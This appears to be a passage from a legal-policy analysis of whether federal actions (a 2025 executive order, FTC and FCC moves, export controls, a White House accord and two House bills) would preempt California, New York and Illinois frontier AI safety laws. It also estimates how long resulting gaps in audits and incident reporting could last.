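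California's provision applies only to incident reporting, so a developer would still have to publish its framework and risk assessments. New York's version, in New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), also covers only incident reporting, but it makes developers send the state a copy of each federal report when they file it. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets a federal standard replace the whole law, but the standard must also require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. No federal rule for frontier models does that today.

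### What the December 2025 order has produced

Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. Until one exists, the order directs federal agencies to act against the state laws the administration considers most onerous.

Trump's order does not preempt any state law. A president can override state law by order only with power from the Constitution, a federal statute or a treaty. The Supreme Court applied this limit in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), after President George W. Bush had instructed state courts to follow an international court's judgment. Texas could ignore the instruction because neither a statute nor a treaty gave it the force of domestic law. Trump's order contains no direct ban on state laws, and it requires agencies to carry it out "consistent with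 applicable law".

| Task in the order | Deadline | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states | January 10, 2026 | Suit against Colorado, with no ruling before the state replaced its law |
| Commerce Department to list onerous state laws | March 11, 2026 | Unclear whether it published the list |
| Commerce Department to attach conditions to broadband grants | March 11, 2026 | Still drafting guidance in March |
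| FCC to consider a disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | No proceeding reported |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to issue a policy statement | March 11, 2026 | Proposed on July 1, not final |
| White House to recommend legislation | None | Framework published on March 20 |

The FCC's deadline to start runs from the date the Commerce Department publishes its list, so the agency has no deadline until then.

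The White House framework asks Congress for a national standard, a request that would be unnecessary if the administration could already displace state laws on its own. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had earlier pressed for federal drone privacy rules, called the framework "light on protection", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

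The order also puts financial pressure on states, which doesn't require preempting their laws. States with laws on the Commerce Department's list would lose access to federal broadband money that is not for building networks. In March 2026 the department's telecommunications agency told S&P Global Market Intelligence that it was still working on guidance for these funds. The order asks every agency to consider making other grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI law while it receives the money. A state that accepted would keep its law on the books but create a regulatory gap by agreeing not to enforce it. It could refuse the money, though that might be hard for a poorer state.

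### Could the Justice Department win in court?

The task force may argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful for some other reason. The preemption argument is weak because it needs a federal regulation that conflicts with the state law, and no public federal regulation covers how developers assess or report catastrophic risk.

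The commerce argument rests on the dormant Commerce Clause, not preemption. Courts read the Constitution's grant of power over interstate commerce to Congress as an implied limit on the states, even where Congress has passed nothing. The limit mainly prevents states from favoring their own businesses. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although almost all the affected farms were in other states. The frontier laws apply to developers inside and outside the state on the same terms, so after *Ross* they are unlikely to be struck down just because they affect how a company trains a model in Texas.

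The First Amendment is a more serious threat. The order directs the Commerce Department to identify laws that unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information, and the frontier laws mostly require disclosure. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle subjects such as hate speech. Developers could argue that SB 53 makes them publish opinions on a disputed subject. California would answer that the law concerns product safety and lets each company write its own framework, and courts give states more freedom to require factual information about products.

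If California lost on First Amendment grounds, there would be a regulatory gap even though no federal law had displaced the state's. A federal statute with the same disclosure duties would face the same objection, because the First Amendment also binds Congress.

Broadband Breakfast's account mentions a Justice Department challenge to only one state's law, Colorado's. That 2024 law dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions about people, not with catastrophic risk. Elon Musk's company xAI also sued. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but it is hard to say how much, because Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025 amid objections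 from businesses.

Other states have kept legislating. Illinois enacted its frontier AI law seven months after the order, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC can enforce it against AI companies, so, unlike the FCC, it has clear authority over some of what they do. The order told the FTC to explain when this prohibition preempts state laws that require AI models to change "truthful outputs".

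The FTC voted 2–0 on July 1 to propose a policy statement, almost four months late. The statement treats a company as deceptive if it steers its model's answers toward undisclosed objectives, such as an ideological agenda (Arnold & Porter, *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy*, 2026). In its announcement, the FTC (2026) named Colorado's AI Act as a law that seems to force companies to do this, and described such a law as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Colorado's governor had signed a replacement for the act nearly seven weeks earlier.

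The digital rights group EFF (2026) and its co-signers argued in their comments that the FTC cannot preempt AI laws that Congress has not displaced. They are right that the FTC has no general power to preempt such laws. The FTC Act does not expressly preempt state consumer protection law, and states have enforced their own bans on deception alongside it for decades. A policy statement is only the agency's reading of its statute, and after *Loper Bright* judges need not accept that reading.

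A state law that conflicts with federal law would still be preempted, with or without a policy statement. For example, if a state required a company to deceive its customers, the company could not obey both governments. The FTC could also write a binding rule against a deceptive AI practice after finding that the practice was prevalent, and a valid rule can displace state laws that conflict with it.

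Neither possibility threatens the frontier laws much, because they do not require a model to give any particular answer. If a developer's framework says its model will refuse questions about nerve agents, SB 53 requires the developer to follow that framework. But the developer chose the limit and published it, so the objective is not hidden. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which is close to what Section 5 already does.

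### Does the FCC have power over AI models?

The FCC's task in the order is the most direct threat to the frontier laws, because a federal "reporting and disclosure standard" would cover the same subject. The task also has the weakest legal basis. The Communications Act gives the FCC authority over communication by wire and radio. AI companies reach their customers over the internet, but so do banks and newspapers, and the Act does not give the FCC authority over what banks and newspapers sell. The D.C. Circuit ruled in *Mozilla* that without statutory authority over broadband, the agency could not stop states from regulating it, and broadband is much closer to the FCC's usual work than training an AI model is.

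A reasonable counterargument is that federal law could preempt state chatbot laws even without an FCC rule. The Act's definition of an information service includes "generating" information, so a chatbot seems to fit it. The Eighth Circuit classified Charter's internet calls as an information service and held that state regulation of such services conflicts with the federal policy of leaving them unregulated.

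The Eighth Circuit's ruling binds federal courts in seven states, none of which has a frontier AI law. The Second and Ninth Circuits, which cover New York and California, have since allowed state regulation of broadband even though the FCC had classified it as an information service. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, would not have to follow any of these decisions. The information-service argument also does not fit the frontier AI laws well, because many of their duties apply to models that a developer uses only internally and does not offer as a service.

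Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, suggested another basis in September 2025, when he said the agency could step in if a state law effectively prevented the building of modern communications infrastructure. The Act lets the FCC preempt state requirements that have the effect of prohibiting telecommunications service. That power might help a phone company if a state restricted the AI tools that run its network, but a duty to publish a safety framework does not stop anyone from building a network.

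The FCC could also cite the part of *Mozilla* that upheld its rule requiring internet providers to disclose how they manage traffic. The court found authority for that rule in the FCC's duty to report to Congress on barriers to entering the communications business. A similar rule for AI developers would need a link between catastrophic risk and competition in communications, which is hard to see. Even with such a link, the FCC would still need authority to preempt the state laws.

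### Testing, export controls and the White House accord

In June 2026 another executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. It disclaims any licensing requirement. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

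On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats these events as licensing in practice. Federal officials can evidently keep a model off the market, even though they have published no standard for approval.

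The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies made these commitments to the president voluntarily, so missing a deadline would not violate a federal rule.

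A company arguing that any of this preempts state law would probably start with *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). California had required insurers to disclose information about policies they sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. Presidents had preferred to settle Holocaust-era insurance claims through voluntary cooperation, and had made executive agreements with Germany and other countries to do so. The Supreme Court struck down California's law by five votes to four because it interfered with the president's foreign policy. The case shows that a voluntary federal approach can sometimes defeat a state disclosure law, even without an act of Congress.

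But *Garamendi* depended on agreements with foreign governments, which presidents have long had independent power to make. Five years later, in *Medellín*, the Court described that power as narrow. The 2026 accord is between the White House and American companies, and it concerns how they manage their own products. A treaty or executive agreement with China or Britain on frontier models would make the argument much stronger, especially if it kept secret some test results that a state wanted published.

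Export controls have a firmer basis because they rest on a statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and bind the companies that receive them. If a state ordered a developer to release a model that the Commerce Department had told it to withhold, federal law would preempt the state order. None of the three frontier laws requires developers to release a model. They also let developers redact published documents to protect national security or comply with federal law, which removes the most likely source of conflict. An export order about one company's models is also weak support for the claim that federal law occupies the whole field of AI safety.

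A different weakness of the testing framework is that the government withholds its details. In cases such as *Geier* and *Sprietsma*, courts examined an agency's published reasons to decide whether it wanted an activity to remain free of further rules. A company relying on the framework would have to show that state reporting duties defeat its purpose, without a public record of those details. The framework is also voluntary, which makes this harder because *Kansas v. Garcia* requires preemption to rest on federal law, not an official's preference. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, cannot supply that law because Congress has not given it power to write binding rules.

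The accord might affect state law in another way. If the January standards include a reporting system equivalent to California's, the state could designate them as federal guidance under SB 53. Developers that chose to follow the standards would then face state penalties for violating them. Illinois's law would be harder to satisfy because it requires a federal document that makes audits mandatory.

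### How this differs from the earlier cases

Option sellers in the 1970s and Amazon in 2025 could each cite a statute that made one federal agency the only regulator, but frontier AI developers have no comparable statute. The FTC shares its power over deception with the states, and the FCC probably has no power over frontier AI.

Under present law, a regulatory gap would open only if a court accepted one of these weak claims or a state gave up its law under pressure. Even a temporary ruling could open one. A preliminary order against SB 53 might last a year or more during appeals, and California could not enforce the law in that time, even if it eventually won. The FAA's fact sheet had a similar effect on cities that could not afford to challenge it in court, but California, New York and Illinois have large legal departments and good reason to defend their laws.

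If the state laws were blocked, federal testing might still alert the government to a dangerous model before its release, but nobody would have to publish a risk assessment, and employees who reported a danger would lose the protections those laws give them.

Congress could create a regulatory gap without any of these legal difficulties. For example, a draft House bill in June would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

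## Would the AI bills in Congress open a gap?

The bills would probably open a gap of at least several months. The two main House proposals of 2026 would bar states from enforcing their frontier AI laws as soon as either bill was enacted, while many of the federal duties meant to replace those laws would start months or years later.

The first attempt, a ten-year moratorium on most state laws aimed at AI, included no federal replacement. The House passed it in May 2025 as part of a large tax and spending bill. Senate Republicans turned it into a condition on federal broadband money and then offered to shorten it to five years, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that the moratorium would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing". Under the later proposals, states would give up some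 authority in exchange for the federal government taking on duties of its own.

### What the June draft would require, and when

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. Insurance Journal reported that technology companies praised it and consumer groups criticized it. Trahan had already faced significant pushback over its three-year bar on state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

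The frontier provisions draw heavily on California's SB 53, including its computing threshold and its revenue threshold for "large" developers. A large developer would have to publish and follow a safety framework. Any frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

The draft goes further than any state on audits. It would require large developers to undergo an audit every six months by an auditor licensed by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The auditor would check whether the company had obeyed the law and whether its safeguards were good enough, which the draft defines as the model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk. Illinois's auditors check only compliance, but Illinois makes companies publish a redacted audit report. The federal reports would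 go to CAISI and be exempt from public records requests.

These duties would start at different times.

| Provision of the June draft | When it starts |
|---|---|
| Bar on state laws regulating model development | On enactment |
| Public report with each new model | On enactment |
| Alert to law enforcement within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | On enactment |
| Protection for employees who report violations of federal AI law | On enactment |
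| Incident reports to CAISI | When CAISI opens a reporting channel, due within 180 days |
| Published safety framework | Within one year |
| Licensed audits | Within one year on paper, but only after CAISI writes rules and licenses auditors, with no deadline for either |
| State attorneys general receive reports and may sue | After federal regulations, with no deadline |

Even if CAISI acted promptly, large developers could go up to a year without any legal duty to publish a framework. Some state duties might survive in the meantime, because the draft preserves state laws on what happens "upon or after" a model's deployment. A state could argue that this covers incidents involving models already on sale. State framework and audit requirements are more likely to be preempted because they mostly concern what a company does before release.

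The audit provision also requires companies to hire a licensed auditor within a year but does not require CAISI to license any by then. Read literally, it would make a company without a licensed auditor liable for up to $1 million a day even if no such auditor existed. Like the strict default in the hazardous waste law, that could give companies a reason to want the rules finished. But the Justice Department probably would not sue a company for failing to do something impossible, and state attorneys general could not sue until federal regulations let them opt in.

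The draft authorizes $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, but Congress would have to provide the money in separate spending bills. The section establishing CAISI would expire three years after enactment, along with the framework, the audits and the bar on state laws. The agency could spend much of that time writing rules that would soon lapse.

### How much state law would the bar displace?

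The draft bars any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Supporters and critics generally expect this to cover the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. They disagree about what else it covers, which affects the size of the gap. Most of the draft's duties for developers apply only to frontier models, so most other state laws that the bar displaced would have no federal replacement.

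Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, thinks the bar is broad. No existing preemption statute uses the words "specifically regulating", so he reasons from how courts have read similar ones. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from animals that could not walk. Federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, and the justices found that the sales ban in effect regulated how they operated. By the same logic, Bullock expects judges to strike down a state law that a company can realistically obey only by changing how it trains a model, even if the law is addressed to someone else. He thinks parts of Texas's AI law and Colorado's new one would almost certainly be struck down, and that child-safety laws for chatbots, such as Idaho's, might be.

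Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replies that Bullock keeps writing "AI development" where the draft refers to developing an AI *model*. The draft defines a model as the numerical weights that training produces. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model is developing a system, and the draft expressly preserves state laws on systems, products and services. Texas's law does not let its attorney general seek civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. Idaho's chatbot operators can comply by using disclosures, filters and age settings, without changing the model.

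The newsletter's reading of the text is better for most existing state laws, but it understates how many companies develop models in the draft's sense. Anyone who fine-tunes an existing model, adjusting its weights with further training, counts as the developer of the new version. That includes many ordinary businesses, and the bar covers models of any size. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also questions where the line between development and deployment falls.

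Bullock's stronger objection is that the bar would block future state safety laws. As models become more capable, states may want to pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would not have had enough support in 2026.

Both writers think the bar would probably cover at least part of AB 2013, a California law that requires generative AI developers to publish information about their training data. The draft's closest counterpart is a pilot program to design a template for documenting models and data. Because nobody would have to use the template, CAISI could not close that gap by writing its rules faster.

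### A hypothetical calendar for Illinois's audits

Suppose Congress enacted the June draft on July 1, 2027, and its bar on state laws took effect that day. Illinois's audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, so the bar would not eliminate any required audits in the first six months. The gap would be any months after that in which neither Illinois nor the federal government requires an audit.

The count assumes that courts apply the bar to Illinois's audits. It also assumes, generously, that CAISI licenses enough auditors on the day it finishes its rules and that the federal duty begins that day.

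If the rules took 12 months, federal audits would start on July 1, 2028, and the gap would last six months. Twelve months would be fast, because the draft allows 60 days to establish CAISI and another three months to appoint its director, who might then have only about seven months to propose the rules, take comments and finish them.

If the rules took 30 months, federal audits would start on January 1, 2030, after a 24-month gap. The whole arrangement would expire six months later.

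In the third case, the audit rules take 54 months, roughly as long as the FAA took to put its general drone rule into effect after Congress ordered it. The audit rules would be ready on January 1, 2032, but CAISI's authority to write them would have expired on July 1, 2030. Illinois could presumably enforce its own duty again once that authority expired, so the gap would last 30 months. If Congress kept renewing the law unchanged, the gap would last 48 months.

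| Time to write the rules | Rules ready | Months without audits: June draft | Same, with a standard-in-effect clause | Same, with a pause ending July 1, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | July 1, 2028 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 30 months | January 1, 2030 | 24 | 0 | 6 |
| 54 months | January 1, 2032 | 30 (48 if renewed) | 0 | 6 |

A standard-in-effect clause would let Illinois's audits continue until federal audits began, so there would be no gap however late the federal rules were. The clause would have to define "in effect" carefully. If a final rule counted as being in effect, Illinois would lose its audits while CAISI was still reviewing auditors' applications.

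The June draft sets no deadline for the audit rules, so the table instead assumes that the pause would end if the rules were not ready by July 1, 2028, the date by which the draft would require audits. This limits the gap to six months in every case. With a 180-day deadline, the pause would end on December 28, 2027, four days before Illinois's duty starts, and all three gaps would fall to zero.

These months are not a direct measure of lost safety. Bullock expects Illinois's audits to weaken over time because developers choose and pay their auditors and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for them. The White House accord also commits six companies to hire outside auditors, so some audits might continue, though only voluntarily.

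### What the FRONTIER Act changed

The two sponsors introduced a narrower bill on July 23, 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would give the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write the main rules.

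The bill splits the audit into two parts. Large developers would need a yearly check on whether they had followed their own frameworks, starting within a year of enactment. Any competent auditor with no financial tie to the company could do it without a license. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed organization to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. That duty would begin a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first organization able to do this.

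On the same hypothetical calendar, the gap in Illinois's audits would last six months for the largest developers, no matter how late the federal rules were. This is an improvement on the June draft. The deeper assessments would still depend on the rules. If the rules took 54 months, the first assessments would be due in January 2033 at the earliest, and states could not require their own in the meantime.

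The gap in incident reporting would be shorter. The bill sets a 72-hour deadline, as New York and Illinois do, but developers would report through a channel that the Under Secretary would have 180 days to open. Until it opens, developers would have to report only incidents that put lives in imminent danger, and those reports would go to law enforcement.

The bar on state laws is much narrower than in June. It covers public disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, and it preserves state laws on deployment, consumer protection and children's safety. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) says the bar matches the subjects the bill itself regulates and lists the three state frontier laws as examples of its targets. Bullock had written that such a one-to-one exchange "would be a very reasonable compromise".

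The text may not do what the summary describes. It bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. Illinois could argue that duties it enacted in 2026 are not new. If a judge agreed, existing state laws would survive and the gap in audits would not open, although states could not add to those laws.

The bar also has no expiry date, and it covers companies and models that the federal duties do not. Illinois's audit duty applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The FRONTIER Act's audit duty has a lower revenue threshold, $50 million over three years, but it also requires at least $1 billion in AI spending. A frontier developer with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $700 million on AI would therefore have to hire an auditor under Illinois law but not under the federal bill.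 The bar would probably stop Illinois from enforcing its rule.

Smaller models raise the same problem. The federal duties cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the bar on state catastrophic-risk rules covers any AI model. If better training methods made a smaller model dangerous, neither the states nor the federal government could require its developer to publish a safety framework under these laws. The Under Secretary could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, so the agency could widen this gap and only Congress could close it. The June draft has a similar mismatch, though its bar would expire.

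From the first day, however, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days with renewals. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on that ground in any other way. The government could therefore stop a danger it knew about before it had written any rules, but it would be less likely to know about one until the reports and audits began.

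### The case for preempting early

The sponsors' main argument is uniformity. Their op-ed gave it as a key reason for the June draft, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin warned that fifty different state laws would help China overtake the United States.

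The three frontier laws are too similar to give that argument much support. It is stronger for future laws. A company cannot sensibly train a separate frontier model for each state, so one state's rule on training could determine what people everywhere can use, and that state might give too little weight to the benefits lost elsewhere. But a catastrophe would also cross state lines, and a state that gave too little weight to harm elsewhere could regulate too little. These cross-state effects support a federal minimum at least as much as they support a ban on stricter state rules.

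National security is a better reason for federal control. Judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid may require classified information and specialists that few states have. Bullock argues that, whether or not the June 2026 export control order against Anthropic was wise, officials had to improvise with powers Congress had not designed for AI, and the company had no due process.

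He also thinks Congress should start building federal expertise now. AI could pose extremely serious security risks within ten years, and possibly within two. Only the federal government has the resources and constitutional role to manage them, and it can't assemble a capable regulator in a few months. Even an agency that began badly would have legal powers and staff ready when political support for using them arrived.

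Federal rules could also improve on state law. California requires companies to have a framework but cannot make them write an informative one, and Bullock describes xAI's as cursory but compliant. Under the June draft, the Commerce Department could set minimum quality standards, but Bullock notes that the draft does not make clear what happens if an auditor finds a company's safeguards inadequate.

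These are good reasons to pass federal duties soon, but not to end state duties before the federal ones begin. Keeping the state duties for another year would cost developers little, because the June draft takes some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from a California law that companies already comply with.

The best argument for an immediate bar is political. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and Trahan accepted it in return for federal oversight. Some supporters might abandon a bill that gave companies no early relief. They could also reasonably worry that states would rush to pass stricter laws before the federal rules were in place.

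Congress could address the second concern by barring new state laws while leaving existing ones in force until each matching federal duty began. Chemicals law does something similar by sparing state restrictions adopted before a federal review starts. This approach would also give companies a reason to want the federal rules finished, because those rules would release them from state duties. Either House bill would release them on the first day.

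### Where the proposals stand after the midterms

Neither House proposal is close to becoming law. As of September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded only that the House had referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced. Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January. That may change the terms of a bill, since Bullock reports that a House Democratic commission on AI thought the June draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Democrats could ask for stronger federal duties, a narrower bar on state laws, or both, but they would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

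In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have held talks on federal AI legislation. No text is public, so it is unclear whether or when the legislation would override state laws. Cruz led the push for the 2025 moratorium, while Thune and Klobuchar sponsored a 2023 bill that would have required companies to report to the Commerce Department on high-impact AI systems. In January, Thune will lose his position as majority leader and Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee.

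Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined more demanding legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would shape the rules to benefit itself.

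A regulator would need trained evaluators and agreed tests before it could use most of these powers. If Congress granted the powers and immediately barred state laws, the gap could last longer than under the FRONTIER Act, whose compliance audits do not depend on a new agency being ready.
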